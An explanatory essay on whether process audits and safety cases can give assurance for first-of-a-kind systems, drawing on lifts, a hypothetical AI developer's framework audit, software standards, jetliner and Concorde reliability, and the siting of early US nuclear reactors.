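# Whether process assurance can cover first-of-a-kind systems with unknown hazards

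## What does a process audit check, and when is a system first of its kind?

Process assurance bases trust in a system on how people built, managed and checked it, while product assurance bases trust on tests, analysis or operation of the system itself. Most safety-critical industries use both. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists finance, cybersecurity, nuclear power, oil and gas, and aviation as fields where outsiders already check whether companies follow their rules. It explores how the companies that build the most capable AI systems could commission similar checks.

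An auditor checks procedures against standards of good practice, which engineers write largely from past accidents, near misses and faults. This works well for a passenger lift of ordinary design. The value of a clean audit is much less clear when no earlier system closely resembles the one being audited, as with the first nuclear reactors, the first crewed spacecraft, a drug that no human has taken, or an AI system more capable than any before it.

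### The basic terms, applied to a lift

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to serious harm. In a lift, a worn suspension rope is a hazard, and so is a car that can move with its doors open. A hazard list is the set of hazards given in a standard, framework or analysis for a developer to look for. Lift makers start with a long list based on operating experience, which is the record of use, failures and near misses of a system or closely related ones.

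Suppose an inspector confirms that an elevator's welders held the right qualifications, that someone other than the designer reviewed the brake drawings, and that the factory logged every defect. These checks give the building's owner process assurance. If the inspector then loads the car past its rated weight and trips the emergency brake, the owner has product assurance too. The brake test is weak evidence if nobody calibrated the instruments, so product evidence also depends on some process evidence.

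A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The lift's maker might claim that the car cannot fall, support the claim with rope calculations, brake tests and a maintenance plan, and limit it to passengers in an eight-storey office block. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, contrasts safety cases with standards, which in essence specify only the evidence a developer must produce. In a safety case, the developer must also explain why the evidence supports the claim.

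Part of the evidence may be a probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list accident scenarios and add up their probabilities to estimate the chance of an accident. Engineers also protect the lift in ways that depend less on a complete list of scenarios. One is defence in depth, which means using several independent barriers so that one unforeseen failure does not cause an accident. The lift has ropes, a brake that grips the guide rails, and a buffer at the bottom of the shaft. Another is staged exposure, which means raising the dose, power, autonomy or number of people at risk in steps, with a check after each. For example, the lift carries sandbags first, then a technician, then the public.

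### An audit of an imaginary AI developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" broadly to mean a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. A process audit focuses on the activities and records. One might take place at Larkfield, a hypothetical developer that has just released a new model.

The auditor first needs criteria to check the company against. These could come from a law or an industry standard, but Larkfield chooses its own safety framework, a document in which an AI company sets out how it will keep catastrophic risks from its systems at an acceptable level. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. Commitments in these documents are often too vague to assess, so Larkfield breaks each one into an objective and a set of controls, which are specific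 policies, tasks or technical measures that an outsider can verify. In a mock example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is to keep the safety case accurate after the company releases the model. The controls are two named staff who monitor the safety case, an escalation protocol for the engineer on call, a system for sorting user feedback, a meeting after each release, and a quarterly review of the threat model, which is the company's account of who or what could cause harm with the system, and how.

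The auditor tests a random selection of controls for each objective. Organisation charts and board minutes show who is responsible for what. Process documents, approval emails and request tickets show whether a control exists and whether anyone uses it. Staff interviews reveal unwritten habits, and in a walkthrough the auditor follows one piece of work from start to finish. With deeper access, the auditor could also read system logs or test the model directly, which would add product assurance. Several published schemes for auditing AI developers combine process and product assurance. An auditor who sees only charts and minutes can miss where practice has drifted from policy.

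At Larkfield, most of the sampled controls pass. But the third-quarter threat-model review was missed because the person who ran it had left, and one on-call engineer cannot find the escalation protocol. The auditor records both deviations, judges whether they are serious enough to change the overall conclusion, and in this example decides they are not.

The auditor then gives a conclusion in a conventional form. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is a national edition of the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past accounts. It provides for two levels of assurance. For "reasonable assurance", the auditor does enough work to make a positive statement, and the sample wording is "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". For "limited assurance", the auditor does less work and reports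 only that nothing came to light to suggest a material failure. Larkfield pays for reasonable assurance and gets the positive statement, which refers to its safety framework instead of a law.

By signing, the auditor asserts only that, on the evidence gathered, Larkfield did what its framework committed it to do during the period examined, apart from lapses too small to matter. This assertion can still be wrong. Homewood and colleagues point out that auditors have a commercial interest in keeping large clients, and that employees may withhold what they know for fear of retaliation or loss of pay.

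The auditor does not assert that the model is safe or that the commitments were good enough. Homewood and colleagues treat the adequacy of the commitments as a matter for a separate review. Certification of ordinary manufacturers has a similar limit. A lift factory, for example, may hold a certificate under ISO 9001, a quality management standard. In 2009, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) told customers in *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* that the standard's requirements apply to a company's management system, not its products. The two bodies have since replaced that notice, but they made the same distinction for food safety in 2022. Their *Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000* says that a certified food company may still have to recall what it sells.

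The opinion can also become outdated. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants text allows for a warning that a past evaluation of controls may not hold for future periods, because conditions change or compliance worsens. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, think this problem is greater for AI developers, because a model can change within months of an annual audit.

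ISAE 3000 does not fully close the gap between following a framework and having a good one. Under it, an auditor may accept a framework only if it is suitable, which includes being complete. A framework is complete if following it would not lead the company to omit factors that "could reasonably be expected to affect decisions" by the people who rely on the report. Nobody could reasonably expect a hazard that nobody has imagined, so a framework that doesn't mention it can pass without the auditor doing anything wrong. An auditor who suspects that the framework misses a whole area can decline the work, qualify the opinion, or confine it to the parts for which suitable criteria exist and tell readers so.

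### Degrees of novelty

A system is first of its kind when it differs so much from its predecessors that their record is little help in assessing it. This is a matter of degree, and a system can be new in one respect and familiar in others.

The lift could be new in several ways. If the maker replaces the steel ropes with a carbon-fibre band, the technology is new, and decades of knowledge about how steel frays before it breaks no longer help the inspector. The record on doors still applies. If the maker keeps the steel but installs it in a shaft ten times taller, the combination has no record even though every part does, and the rope may sway with the building in a way that no short rope could. A fire service might want to use the lift to evacuate people during a fire. The machine is then unchanged, but its record comes from lifts that people avoided in fires, so it doesn't cover this use.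 On an offshore platform, the surroundings are new, and salt air and constant motion make the maker's knowledge of corrosion and wear unreliable.

AI systems are often new in several of these ways at once. A developer may change the training method, train a much larger model, connect a question-answering model to tools that let it act, or release it among other AI agents and determined attackers. Brundage and colleagues observe that, other things equal, the risks and capabilities of the most capable systems are the least well understood because those systems are new. They add that new products, settings and designs keep changing the systems afterwards, for example when a developer builds a model into software that acts with growing autonomy. A record that described the system accurately may therefore be inaccurate a few months later, even if nobody has retrained the model.

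Judging novelty hazard by hazard seems more useful than putting a single label on the whole system. A laboratory such as Safe Superintelligence, which has released no product, has no operating experience with customers. But theft of model files is a hazard known across the industry, so an auditor can compare the laboratory's defences with established security practice. The auditor has no established practice to use for behaviour that no earlier model was capable of.

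### Unknown and underappreciated hazards

An underappreciated hazard is one that someone had identified but people thought was less likely or less severe than it was. An unknown hazard is one that nobody involved had identified when the system was approved. The two are easy to confuse after an accident because the victims were surprised either way.

An auditor can check how a reported hazard was handled, but has no record to inspect for a hazard nobody has thought of. Suppose a lift mechanic reports that the door sensor sometimes misses a thin object such as a dog's lead, and the maker files the report as a rare nuisance. The auditor can read the report, ask who rated the risk and on what evidence, and find out whether anyone objected. Suppose instead that the new carbon-fibre band vibrates at one height and slowly loosens a bolt, and nobody has thought of this. The defect log then looks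 the same as it would if the bolt were sound.

The 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, shows that even when a warning exists, whether a process audit catches the problem depends on what the auditor checks. Gomez and colleagues recount that the company had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, yet left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. An auditor who read only the policies could have found no problem, while one who compared the list of known vulnerabilities with the record of repairs would have had a fair chance of finding the gap.

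An honest misjudgement is harder to catch than this sort of neglect. If the lift maker's engineers follow the rating procedure and still arrive at a probability that is far too low, the auditor may find full compliance. To notice the error, someone would have to redo the estimate, which takes expertise in lifts as well as in auditing.

*Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) sorts extreme surprises into events unknown to everyone, events known to others but not to the people concerned, and events that people had judged too improbable to worry about. The second kind is an intermediate case. The hazard counts as unknown because nobody involved had identified it, but a warning exists somewhere. An auditor can at least check how widely the developer looked for such warnings, including whether its staff read other companies' incident reports,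 brought in specialists from neighbouring fields, or talked to anyone outside the company.

### Two opposed answers

Sceptics hold that a procedure earns its authority only from a history in which people who followed it had fewer accidents than people who did not. Without that history, an auditor can confirm that the developer followed the steps but has no reason to think that the steps reduce the risk. Some sceptics doubt the link even where a history exists. Standards for safety-critical software commonly set levels of rigour, with the strictest development methods reserved for the gravest consequences. McDermid, a critic of these schemes, questions how much evidence there is that risk really varies with the level. *Approaches to Safety Assurance* (2015), a set of slides, makes a milder point by comparing a development process to a cake recipe. Following the recipe raises confidence, and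 having a master chef follow it raises confidence further, but neither guarantees a perfect cake, and for a first-of-a-kind system the recipe is also untried.

Defenders of process evidence reply that when no record exists, the quality of the process is the best evidence there is. Tests can also miss unknown hazards, because testers choose them with particular failures in mind. A short run of successful operation reveals little about rare accidents. An outsider can still observe how hard the developer looked for trouble, whether engineers investigated odd results or explained them away, and whether anyone had the power to stop the project. On this view, a developer that does these things well is more likely to find a hazard that nobody has listed. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson describes one method for this search, a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe interactions among components that are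 all working as designed. She reports that analysts can use it early in development to find "unknown unknowns" that previously came to light only in operation. Leveson advocates the method, so the claim needs independent support.

Both sides could be partly right, because the best available evidence may still be too weak to justify putting people at risk. Their main disagreement is about whether the careful practices that reduced harm from known hazards also reduce harm from hazards nobody has identified. An audit of a single new system cannot settle that, so the evidence has to come from older technologies that were once first of their kind and now have a track record.

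## Why does the value of a procedure depend on hazards already known?

An auditor who confirms that a lift maker followed its rope standard learns something about the maker. To conclude anything about the lift, the auditor needs further premises, most of which come from the history of earlier lifts.

### From "they followed the procedure" to "it is safe"

Under a standard for steel ropes, the maker might choose a rope of a certain strength, fix its ends in a certain way, and replace it once an inspector counts too many broken wires in a given length. The inference from "the maker followed the standard" to "the car will not fall" works if four things are true:

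1. The hazard list is complete, so the standard's writers knew every serious way in which a rope can fail.
2. The steps work, so a maker who takes them keeps each of those hazards acceptably small.
3. The maker carried out the steps properly and did not merely record them.
4. The lift stays within the range the writers assumed, with the same kind of rope, load, height and surroundings.

The auditor mostly checks whether the maker carried out the steps. The auditor can also compare the lift with the standard's stated scope, but this helps only if its writers stated the limit that matters. Writers who had only seen steel ropes might not have mentioned the rope material.

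The auditor usually trusts the standard's writers on the other two premises, which they based on decades of rope failures. This is reasonable for an ordinary lift, because people would have learned from accidents by now if steel ropes often failed in some other way or if replacing worn ropes did not prevent falls.

The inspector checks the carbon-fibre band from the earlier example for broken wires and finds none, because the band has no wires. The lift passes, but nobody has learned anything about the band. A careful auditor would spot that the check doesn't suit the band. It would be harder to spot the bolt that the band slowly shakes loose, because nothing in the standard gives anyone a reason to look at it.

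Confidence in the whole inference cannot exceed confidence in its least certain premise. Suppose the building's owner is 99% sure that the maker carried out the steps properly, 95% sure that the steps work, 95% sure that the lift stays within the assumed range, and only 50% sure that the hazard list covers the new band. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all four premises hold is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 44.7%. A flawless audit that raised the 99% to 100% would raise that chance to 45.1%. The lift could still be safe if a premise is false, because a missing hazard may never cause harm, but the audit would then give the owner no reason to believe that the lift is safe.

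### Software standards and failure rates

Software engineers have long argued about whether the prescribed steps work, because their standards depend so heavily on them. Hardware parts corrode and wear out at measurable rates, but software fails when an input triggers a mistake in its specification or design, so statistics on wear don't help. According to *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010), testing before release can generally demonstrate a rate of one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. The target for software whose failure could contribute to the loss of an aircraft is one failure in a billion flying hours.

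Standards commonly fill this gap with the graded levels of rigour mentioned earlier. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, has four "safety integrity levels", the highest of which corresponds to a rate between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion. DO-178B, an airborne software standard since replaced by DO-178C, adds objectives and independent checks at higher levels, but it warns engineers not to infer a failure rate from the level. An engineer who needs a failure rate for the aircraft's safety analysis therefore gets only a statement that the programmers followed the right process.

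Habli and colleagues call the distance between the two a large inductive gap. They cite Redmill, who described the methods attached to each level in IEC 61508 as value judgements about what would support a reasonable claim. They also cite McDermid's doubts about these levels, which McDermid did not regard as conclusive. *Software Safety Arguments* adds that engineers often cannot tell, before or even during operation, whether software built to a given level is as safe as it should be. This is a serious problem for the standards, because their writers need observable results to learn from.

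Strict methods may still be useful. Habli and colleagues mention 1996 case studies by Shooman in which operating data suggested that some software failed less than once in ten million hours. Software can evidently be far more reliable than anyone could have demonstrated beforehand. But a good record does not show how much of that reliability came from the prescribed steps and how much from able programmers or a simple task.

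Habli and colleagues want developers to argue directly about the product. In their example, the software of a long-range air-to-air missile must not contribute to a premature launch. The engineers build two different versions of the component that guards against this, argue that the two will not fail together, and support the claims about each version with tests and a mathematical analysis of its behaviour. A reader can then see how each piece of evidence relates to a premature launch, which they could not learn from a certificate of compliance.

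The example still assumes that the engineers have correctly identified all the hazardous failures. Habli and colleagues expect a full safety case to argue for that assumption, not just state it. The makers of a conventional missile could cite the record of earlier missiles, but the makers of a system without predecessors have no such record. Switching from process evidence to product evidence therefore does not by itself solve the problem of an incomplete hazard list.

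### Why regulators can predict the reliability of jetliners

Civil aviation is an apparent counterexample, because regulators approve new airliners before they carry passengers, based on claims of extreme reliability that usually prove accurate. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017), who studies technology and society at the University of Bristol, argues that this success depends on the history of one kind of aircraft and is little evidence of what regulators could achieve elsewhere.

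Testing is too slow to show that a safety-critical system on a jetliner is as reliable as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires. The FAA requires each such system to run for a billion hours, on average, between failures. A single test system would have to run without failure for more than 114,000 years to accumulate that many hours. Running many copies at once would shorten the test, but not enough to make it practicable.

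Engineers therefore test individual parts and combine the results mathematically. If a part and its backup each have a 0.0001 chance of failing over a given period, multiplying the two gives a one in 100 million chance that both fail. Two modest test programmes seem to have established a probability too low for any test to measure directly.

The multiplication is valid only if the parts fail independently. Birds fly in flocks, so an aircraft that has just taken a bird into one engine is more likely than usual to take one into the other. An engine can also explode and damage the rest of the aircraft. Engineers have no formula for how much to allow for such dependence, and measuring it precisely enough would require the same impossible test.

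Tests of individual parts also have a weakness, which philosophers call the problem of relevance. A test predicts performance in service only if it resembles service in every way that matters, and nobody can list all of those ways. In its bird-strike tests, the FAA fires birds from a cannon into an engine running at full power. It uses freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Specialists still dispute which birds to use, how many to fire, and at what speed.

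Most engineering can tolerate such doubts. Downer cites Vincenti, a historian of engineering, who replies that engineers are after usefulness more than truth, and Constant, who observes that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer accepts this for ordinary products but not for claims about a billion hours. His later essay *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* describes a "march of nines". Going from 99.99% to 99.999% reliability means allowing for events that occur once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 10,000. With each further nine, engineers must account for conditions ten times as rare, which creates more chances that something in their understanding is wrong.

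Downer finds that most of the predictions for jetliners match the service record, although by this reasoning they ought to fail. The predictions can be checked because manufacturers sell thousands of near-identical aircraft, which airlines fly sometimes for 20 hours a day or more. He cites Barnett and Wang's estimate that someone taking a random airline flight every day would need 19,000 years to have a better-than-even chance of dying in a crash.

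Downer argues that regulators judge a new jetliner's reliability from the performance of earlier jetliners, although the paperwork reads as if they derived it from tests and models. They satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, then assume that the new jetliner will be about as reliable as the earlier ones. This works because of what Downer calls design stability, the industry's reluctance to adopt a new design or material until others have used it extensively. Although electronic flight controls and composite materials saved weight and fuel, manufacturers did not put either into airliners until military aircraft had flown with them for decades.

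Design stability explains how regulators can predict reliability, but not how jetliners became so reliable. Downer attributes that to "recursive practice", Constant's term for investigating each failure and using the findings to refine the next design. For example, he traces the rounded windows of modern airliners to the loss of two De Havilland Comets in the early 1950s. Stress had cracked the fuselage at the corners of the rectangular windows, and pressure tests had missed this weakness because they did not reproduce service conditions closely enough.

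Much of what accident investigators learn is very specific, such as how metal fatigues around one arrangement of rivets in damp, salty air. A large design change can make that knowledge irrelevant, so the industry has to keep its aircraft similar if it wants to keep using what it has learned from accidents.

The aviation industry has learned from accidents and near misses what the hazards are and which precautions work, and designs are stable enough that these lessons apply to new aircraft. This history largely establishes three of the premises in the lift example, so an auditor at an aircraft factory can concentrate on whether people are doing the work properly.

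Downer's account is open to dispute over what counts as a new design. Slayton and Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regard the move to composite airframes as a radical innovation. If they are right, a radical change went into passenger service without ruining the safety record, and design stability matters less than Downer thinks. Downer replies that calling such a well-prepared step radical only shows how conservative the industry is. The decades of military use give this reply some support. But a critic could fairly object that Downer has no independent measure of novelty, which makes it easy to classify every success as a small step.

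### Concorde and nuclear reactors

Concorde is Downer's example of a jetliner that broke with the standard design. Its cruising speed of 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice that of other airliners, required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys, unusual landing gear and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. Fourteen entered service, and between 1976 and 2003 the fleet had one serious accident, the crash of Air France Flight 4590 after take-off from Paris in July 2000.

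Concorde had one crash in 27 years, but it made relatively few flights. Downer puts its total at about 50,000, compared with about 232 million for the Boeing 737 over the same period. The Concorde figure is plausible, since it works out at roughly one flight per aircraft every three days. The 737 figure looks too high, because it implies an average of more than 23,000 flights a day, but the comparison does not depend on it. At Concorde's rate of one crash per 50,000 flights, even a tenth of Downer's figure for the 737 would have meant more than 460 crashes.

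A single accident gives only a rough idea of the underlying rate. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about one crash in 9,000 flights to one in two million. Even the favourable end is around five times worse than the risk Barnett and Wang estimated, so Downer's conclusion that Concorde was much less reliable than conventional jetliners seems right.

It is less clear that novelty was the reason. Downer notes that Concorde's engines shared housings, an arrangement that contributed to the accident and that regulations expressly forbid on other jetliners. So at least part of the danger was familiar, and the approving authorities had accepted a departure from an existing rule. That would make it an underappreciated hazard, and an auditor could have asked why the rule did not apply. Downer thinks regulators should have refused to approve such an unprecedented design, and that they probably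 would have if Britain and France had not had so much invested in it politically.

Nuclear reactors matter more to Downer's argument, because regulators approve them with the same kind of calculation but have much less operating experience with which to correct it. About 400 reactors were operating in 2011, before the Fukushima accident. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would have been only about a tenth of what is needed to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require.

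The reactors also differ far more than jetliners do. They use several physical principles, each type has gone through generations of design, and builders adapt plants to local earthquake and flood risks. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts repeatedly argued that the accidents had little bearing on plants of other designs. Downer points out that if accidents elsewhere are irrelevant to a plant, so are years of trouble-free operation elsewhere.

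Downer infers that nobody can objectively know the probability of a meltdown, and that reactors are probably less reliable than their official assessments predict. The first claim follows fairly directly from the lack of data. The second relies on the historical accident rate, which has been higher than those assessments implied. Downer argues that governments should pay more attention to the consequences of an accident, for example by planning evacuations for a severe meltdown and reconsidering building several reactors on one site.

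### Accidents caused by reasonable beliefs

Even in aviation, a false belief can survive decades of experience. In April 1988, a Boeing 737 operated by Aloha Airlines lost about 35 square metres of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses the case to introduce the "epistemic accident", which happens because engineers held a logical, well-founded belief that turned out to be wrong.

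Engineers already knew that some early 737s had imperfections in the fuselage that could lead to cracks, but they believed the cracks would grow slowly enough for routine inspections to find them. They had also divided the skin into panels ten inches square, with metal straps around each one to redirect a crack. If the skin tore, a single panel was supposed to flap open and release the cabin pressure harmlessly. For extra safety the designers allowed for a crack 40 inches long, but the actual tear ran for 18 feet.

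Cracking was therefore on the hazard list, along with a method of controlling it and a calculated margin. An auditor checking the design process would probably have been impressed. The premise that the precautions worked was false, and no amount of evidence that Boeing had followed its procedures would have exposed the error.

The US National Transportation Safety Board saw the accident partly as a failure to carry out the steps, and criticised the airline's maintenance programme as deficient. Aloha maintained that it had complied with all federal requirements. Downer sides with the airline, noting that the report led to few if any sanctions, but this is rather weak evidence. Both explanations could be correct. Better inspections might have caught the cracks, and even without them the straps should have kept the tear small.

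Downer distinguishes epistemic accidents from the "normal accidents" described by the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a normal accident, several trivial faults happen to coincide in a complicated system, and engineers learn little from it because the same coincidence is unlikely to recur. Engineers can learn something about the design from an epistemic accident, which is likely to recur until someone corrects the mistaken belief behind it. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in highly innovative systems. The developer of a first-of-a-kind system is therefore more exposed to them, and has no earlier accidents to learn from.

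Many failures are more ordinary. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off, and early reports suggested that crucial bolts were missing. Downer treats this as an avoidable mistake that rules and oversight should catch. Most new systems contain familiar parts with similarly basic requirements, and an auditor can check those even when the rest of the system is new.

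In the same essay, Downer notes that regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification of an old one, but they cannot define exactly what counts as a light modification. Someone has to judge, often with a lot of money at stake. Downer concludes that outsiders could never fully audit or enforce the practices that made jetliners reliable. One of those practices is deciding whether the old record still applies, which is the most important decision for a system that may be the first of its kind.

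### What process evidence still contributes

Habli and colleagues criticize software standards but still want process evidence. They think a weak process can undermine product evidence that otherwise looks strong. Before relying on a test result, they would ask whether the testers were independent of the designers, whether the test cases covered every defined safety requirement, and whether the tests ran on the final code and the intended hardware. Mathematical proofs also need process evidence, because people make mistakes in proofs and can prove things about a model that does not match the program.

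In *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification*, Guerra and Sheridan (2014) give an example from their work at Adelard, a British safety consultancy. Nuclear operators often buy electronic instruments that were not made for nuclear use and come with incomplete development records. Sometimes the maker worked carefully but lost the documents, and assessors can partly compensate with tests and the instrument's record in the field. But if the maker never tracked versions, nobody can be sure that a good test result applies to the version being installed, and the assessors may have to discount the tests as well.

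Checks like these depend much less on a known list of hazards. A test on the wrong version is useless whether the product is a pressure gauge or an unprecedented AI system. People learned to make such checks from experience of how testers and organisations go wrong, and that experience still applies to a new technology. The rule about counting broken wires, by contrast, has no purpose in a system without wires. An audit of a first-of-a-kind system can therefore support the claim that its test results are genuine, even when it cannot support the claim that the developer tested for the right things.

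Guerra and Sheridan say that a process-based approach works well in stable environments where people can take best practice to imply adequate safety. They also warn that a digital replacement for old equipment is seldom truly equivalent to it, and that its new features may interact with the plant in ways nobody foresaw.

British nuclear regulation requires both kinds of evidence. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), an Office for Nuclear Regulation guide for its inspectors, describes two "legs". The first is production excellence, meaning that the supplier followed current standards, ran a sound quality management system and tested every function. The second is independent confidence-building, in which people independent of the supplier examine the finished system, preferably using different methods. Inspectors may expect less from one leg if the other is strong, but both have to be sound.

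The second leg also tests the first. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the operator has to re-examine the production process for similar errors elsewhere, as well as correcting the faults, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. This gives inspectors some evidence of whether the prescribed steps worked on this system, so they don't have to rely only on how the steps worked on earlier ones.

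The independent team must also examine whether the specification was adequate, so it may notice a missing hazard. But its members read the same literature as the designers and may share their blind spots. In addition to the two legs, ONR's principles require any reliability claim to take account of novelty and of experience in the relevant environment. Without a robust justification, an operator can generally claim only that a computer-based system will fail no more than about three times in every ten demands. Even with the best justification, current techniques support a claim of no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for a single system. Where the most important safety functions need two different systems and one uses a computer, another should work without a computer.

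These limits seem a sensible response to a hazard list that may be incomplete, because they reduce how much depends on the list being right. Further checks on the supplier's paperwork could not do that. But the limits still come from experience. ONR knows roughly how far to trust computer-based protection systems because the industry has used them for decades, and it has alternatives that do not need software.

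For AI, the British regulators have much less to work from. In 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency tried out a "regulatory sandbox", in which regulators and companies work through an innovation together before its wider use. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* (2023) quotes their conclusion that there was "limited established relevant good practice" to use as a benchmark. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for ONR, still judges AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for assessment. It leaves several tasks for the regulator's future framework, including fitting the two legs to AI.

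One difficulty Adelard raises is the range of conditions in which a system's record applies. An AI model can fail on an input unlike its training data. Engineers may find it very hard to estimate how often that will happen, and retraining the model on new data can change that rate. Adelard recommends that the regulator develop and try out its methods on AI that informs, advises or has limited control before moving to fully autonomous systems. The regulator's own trials have so far been cautious. In May 2026, ONR (2026) published the findings of a seven-month project on two uses of AI, both analysing images or video and flagging what they find.

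## What did approval of the first nuclear reactors rest on?

The American officials who judged the first reactors could not draw on decades of operating experience, as today's nuclear regulators can. In 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that then owned the country's reactors, set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee of outside experts to review the dangers of each one. Its chairman, the physicist Edward Teller, later explained that industry's usual trial and error was unacceptable when a single error could endanger a whole city, so "the trials had to be on paper".

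The basic hazard was well known. Splitting uranium atoms in a reactor's core leaves intensely radioactive fission products, which keep giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. If the fuel overheats and melts, the fission products can escape. Nobody knew how many ways this could happen or how often it would.

The committee asked each designer to imagine the worst possible accident and provide equipment to prevent it. If its members could then think of a worse plausible accident, they judged the designer's analysis inadequate. The committee's first engineer objected that safeguards should come from experience, not theory, and resigned after one meeting, citing other duties. The others carried on because they had no better method. From 1951 the AEC also required a written report on every known hazardous feature of a planned reactor, with the experiments, calculations and assumptions behind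 the designer's assessment. The report was close to a modern safety case and had the same weakness when its list of hazards was incomplete.

### Keeping people at a distance

The committee did not rely on imagination alone. By 1948 it had a rule of thumb for the radius of the area that a reactor's operator had to control, which appeared in a 1950 report known as WASH-3:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(thermal power in kilowatts)

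Thermal power is the heat a reactor produces, roughly three times its electrical output. A small reactor with a thermal power of 10,000 kilowatts needed a radius of 0.01 × 100, or one mile. A large modern reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat and would need a radius of 0.01 × 1,732, or just over 17 miles, which encloses about 940 square miles.

The formula was based on a hypothetical accident in which half of the fission products escaped into the open air and drifted away in a cloud. After allowing for weather and evacuation, the committee assumed that a person at the boundary would receive 300 roentgens, a dose that can kill. The square root would follow if the dose falls with the square of the distance, since a reactor four times as powerful would then need twice the radius.

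This rule suited a first-of-a-kind system because it didn't require anyone to know what would cause an accident. A broken pipe, an operator's mistake and an unforeseen fault could all lead to the same radioactive cloud. The committee could still misjudge the weather or the size of the release, but overlooking a hazard weakened its reasoning much less.

### Containment and the "credible" accident

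Electricity companies wanted power stations near their customers because transmission lines were expensive. Engineers offered containment as a substitute for distance. General Electric's designers put a large steel shell around a prototype submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Albany, Schenectady and Troy. Nearly all later American power reactors had a containment building of some kind.

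The three stations below show how much land this saved. Putting each station's thermal power into the formula gives its radius under the 1950 rule.

| Station | Thermal power (megawatts) | Radius under the 1950 rule (miles) | Actual exclusion distance (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elk River, Minnesota | 58 | 2.4 | 0.23 |
| Indian Point, New York | 585 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Dresden, Illinois | 630 | 7.9 | 0.5 |

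The comparison shows how heavily safety now depended on the containment building, though it is a little unfair to the stations because the committee wrote its formula for reactors without containment. To decide whether a building was strong enough, engineers needed an accident to design it for. Designing for the worst accident anyone could conceive of would have limited reactors to sites hundreds of miles from a city, while assuming that every safeguard worked and that nothing had been overlooked would have allowed them anywhere. By about 1960 the regulators had settled on a compromise, the "maximum credible accident", which was the most hazardous release that a single equipment failure or operating error could cause.

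For a reactor cooled by ordinary water, they chose the complete rupture of a large coolant pipe. The water would flash into steam, the fuel would melt, and about 16% of the fission products would enter the containment, which would then leak 0.1% of its contents a day. A person at the edge of the exclusion area was to receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid, in the first two hours. The 25 rem came from the recommended once-in-a-lifetime emergency limit for radiation workers, but the AEC set the thyroid figure arbitrarily.

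The AEC had no failure statistics from which to calculate the probability of an accident. It called an accident "credible" if experienced engineers could take it seriously. They assumed that one failure would start the accident, that the containment would survive it, and that no other credible accident would be worse. The regulators were never sure they had considered every accident.

WASH-740, a 1957 study sponsored by the AEC, dropped the assumption that containment would hold. In its worst case, a large reactor 30 miles from a city would release half of its fission products, killing 3,400 people and injuring 43,000. Experts thought such an accident very unlikely, but their estimates ranged from one chance in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor each year, a spread that mostly reflects how little they knew. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, so Congress added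 $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability.

The AEC published its site criteria in 1962, after acknowledging objections that there was too little experimental and practical data to set specific limits. An AEC draft called for more isolated sites when a reactor was novel and no prototype had proved its design. The AEC also expected the licensed plants to provide the operating experience for weighing engineered safeguards against isolation, so the first plants were in effect supplying evidence for the rule used to approve them.

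The staff found that the criteria agreed well with earlier decisions. For Dresden, the calculated exclusion distance was half a mile, the same as the actual one. This agreement is evidence of consistency but hardly of safety, because the staff had written the criteria to describe existing practice.

The criteria included one explicit allowance for being wrong. A town of more than 25,000 people had to be at least one and a third times as far from the plant as the outer edge of the thinly populated zone around it. The staff added this margin because an accident worse than the maximum credible one remained possible. An industry committee complained, correctly, that the multiplier had no technical basis, but a margin against unforeseen accidents can hardly have a precise one.

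By this time, a fission product had to pass through the metal cladding around the fuel, the coolant system and the containment before it reached the public, and distance gave some protection after that. In the 1960s, nuclear regulators began to call this approach defence in depth. It depends on no single failure breaking several barriers at once.

### Destroying reactors on purpose

The AEC also ran tests that no electricity company could have risked. At a remote site in Idaho, engineers from Argonne National Laboratory built BORAX-I, a small water-cooled reactor, and deliberately made its power surge. They used springs to eject a control rod, which slows the reaction by absorbing neutrons, from the core. The extra heat turned water into steam, and since the reaction needed liquid water to slow its neutrons, the power fell again. Experiments in 1953 showed that this happened without any action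 by an operator.

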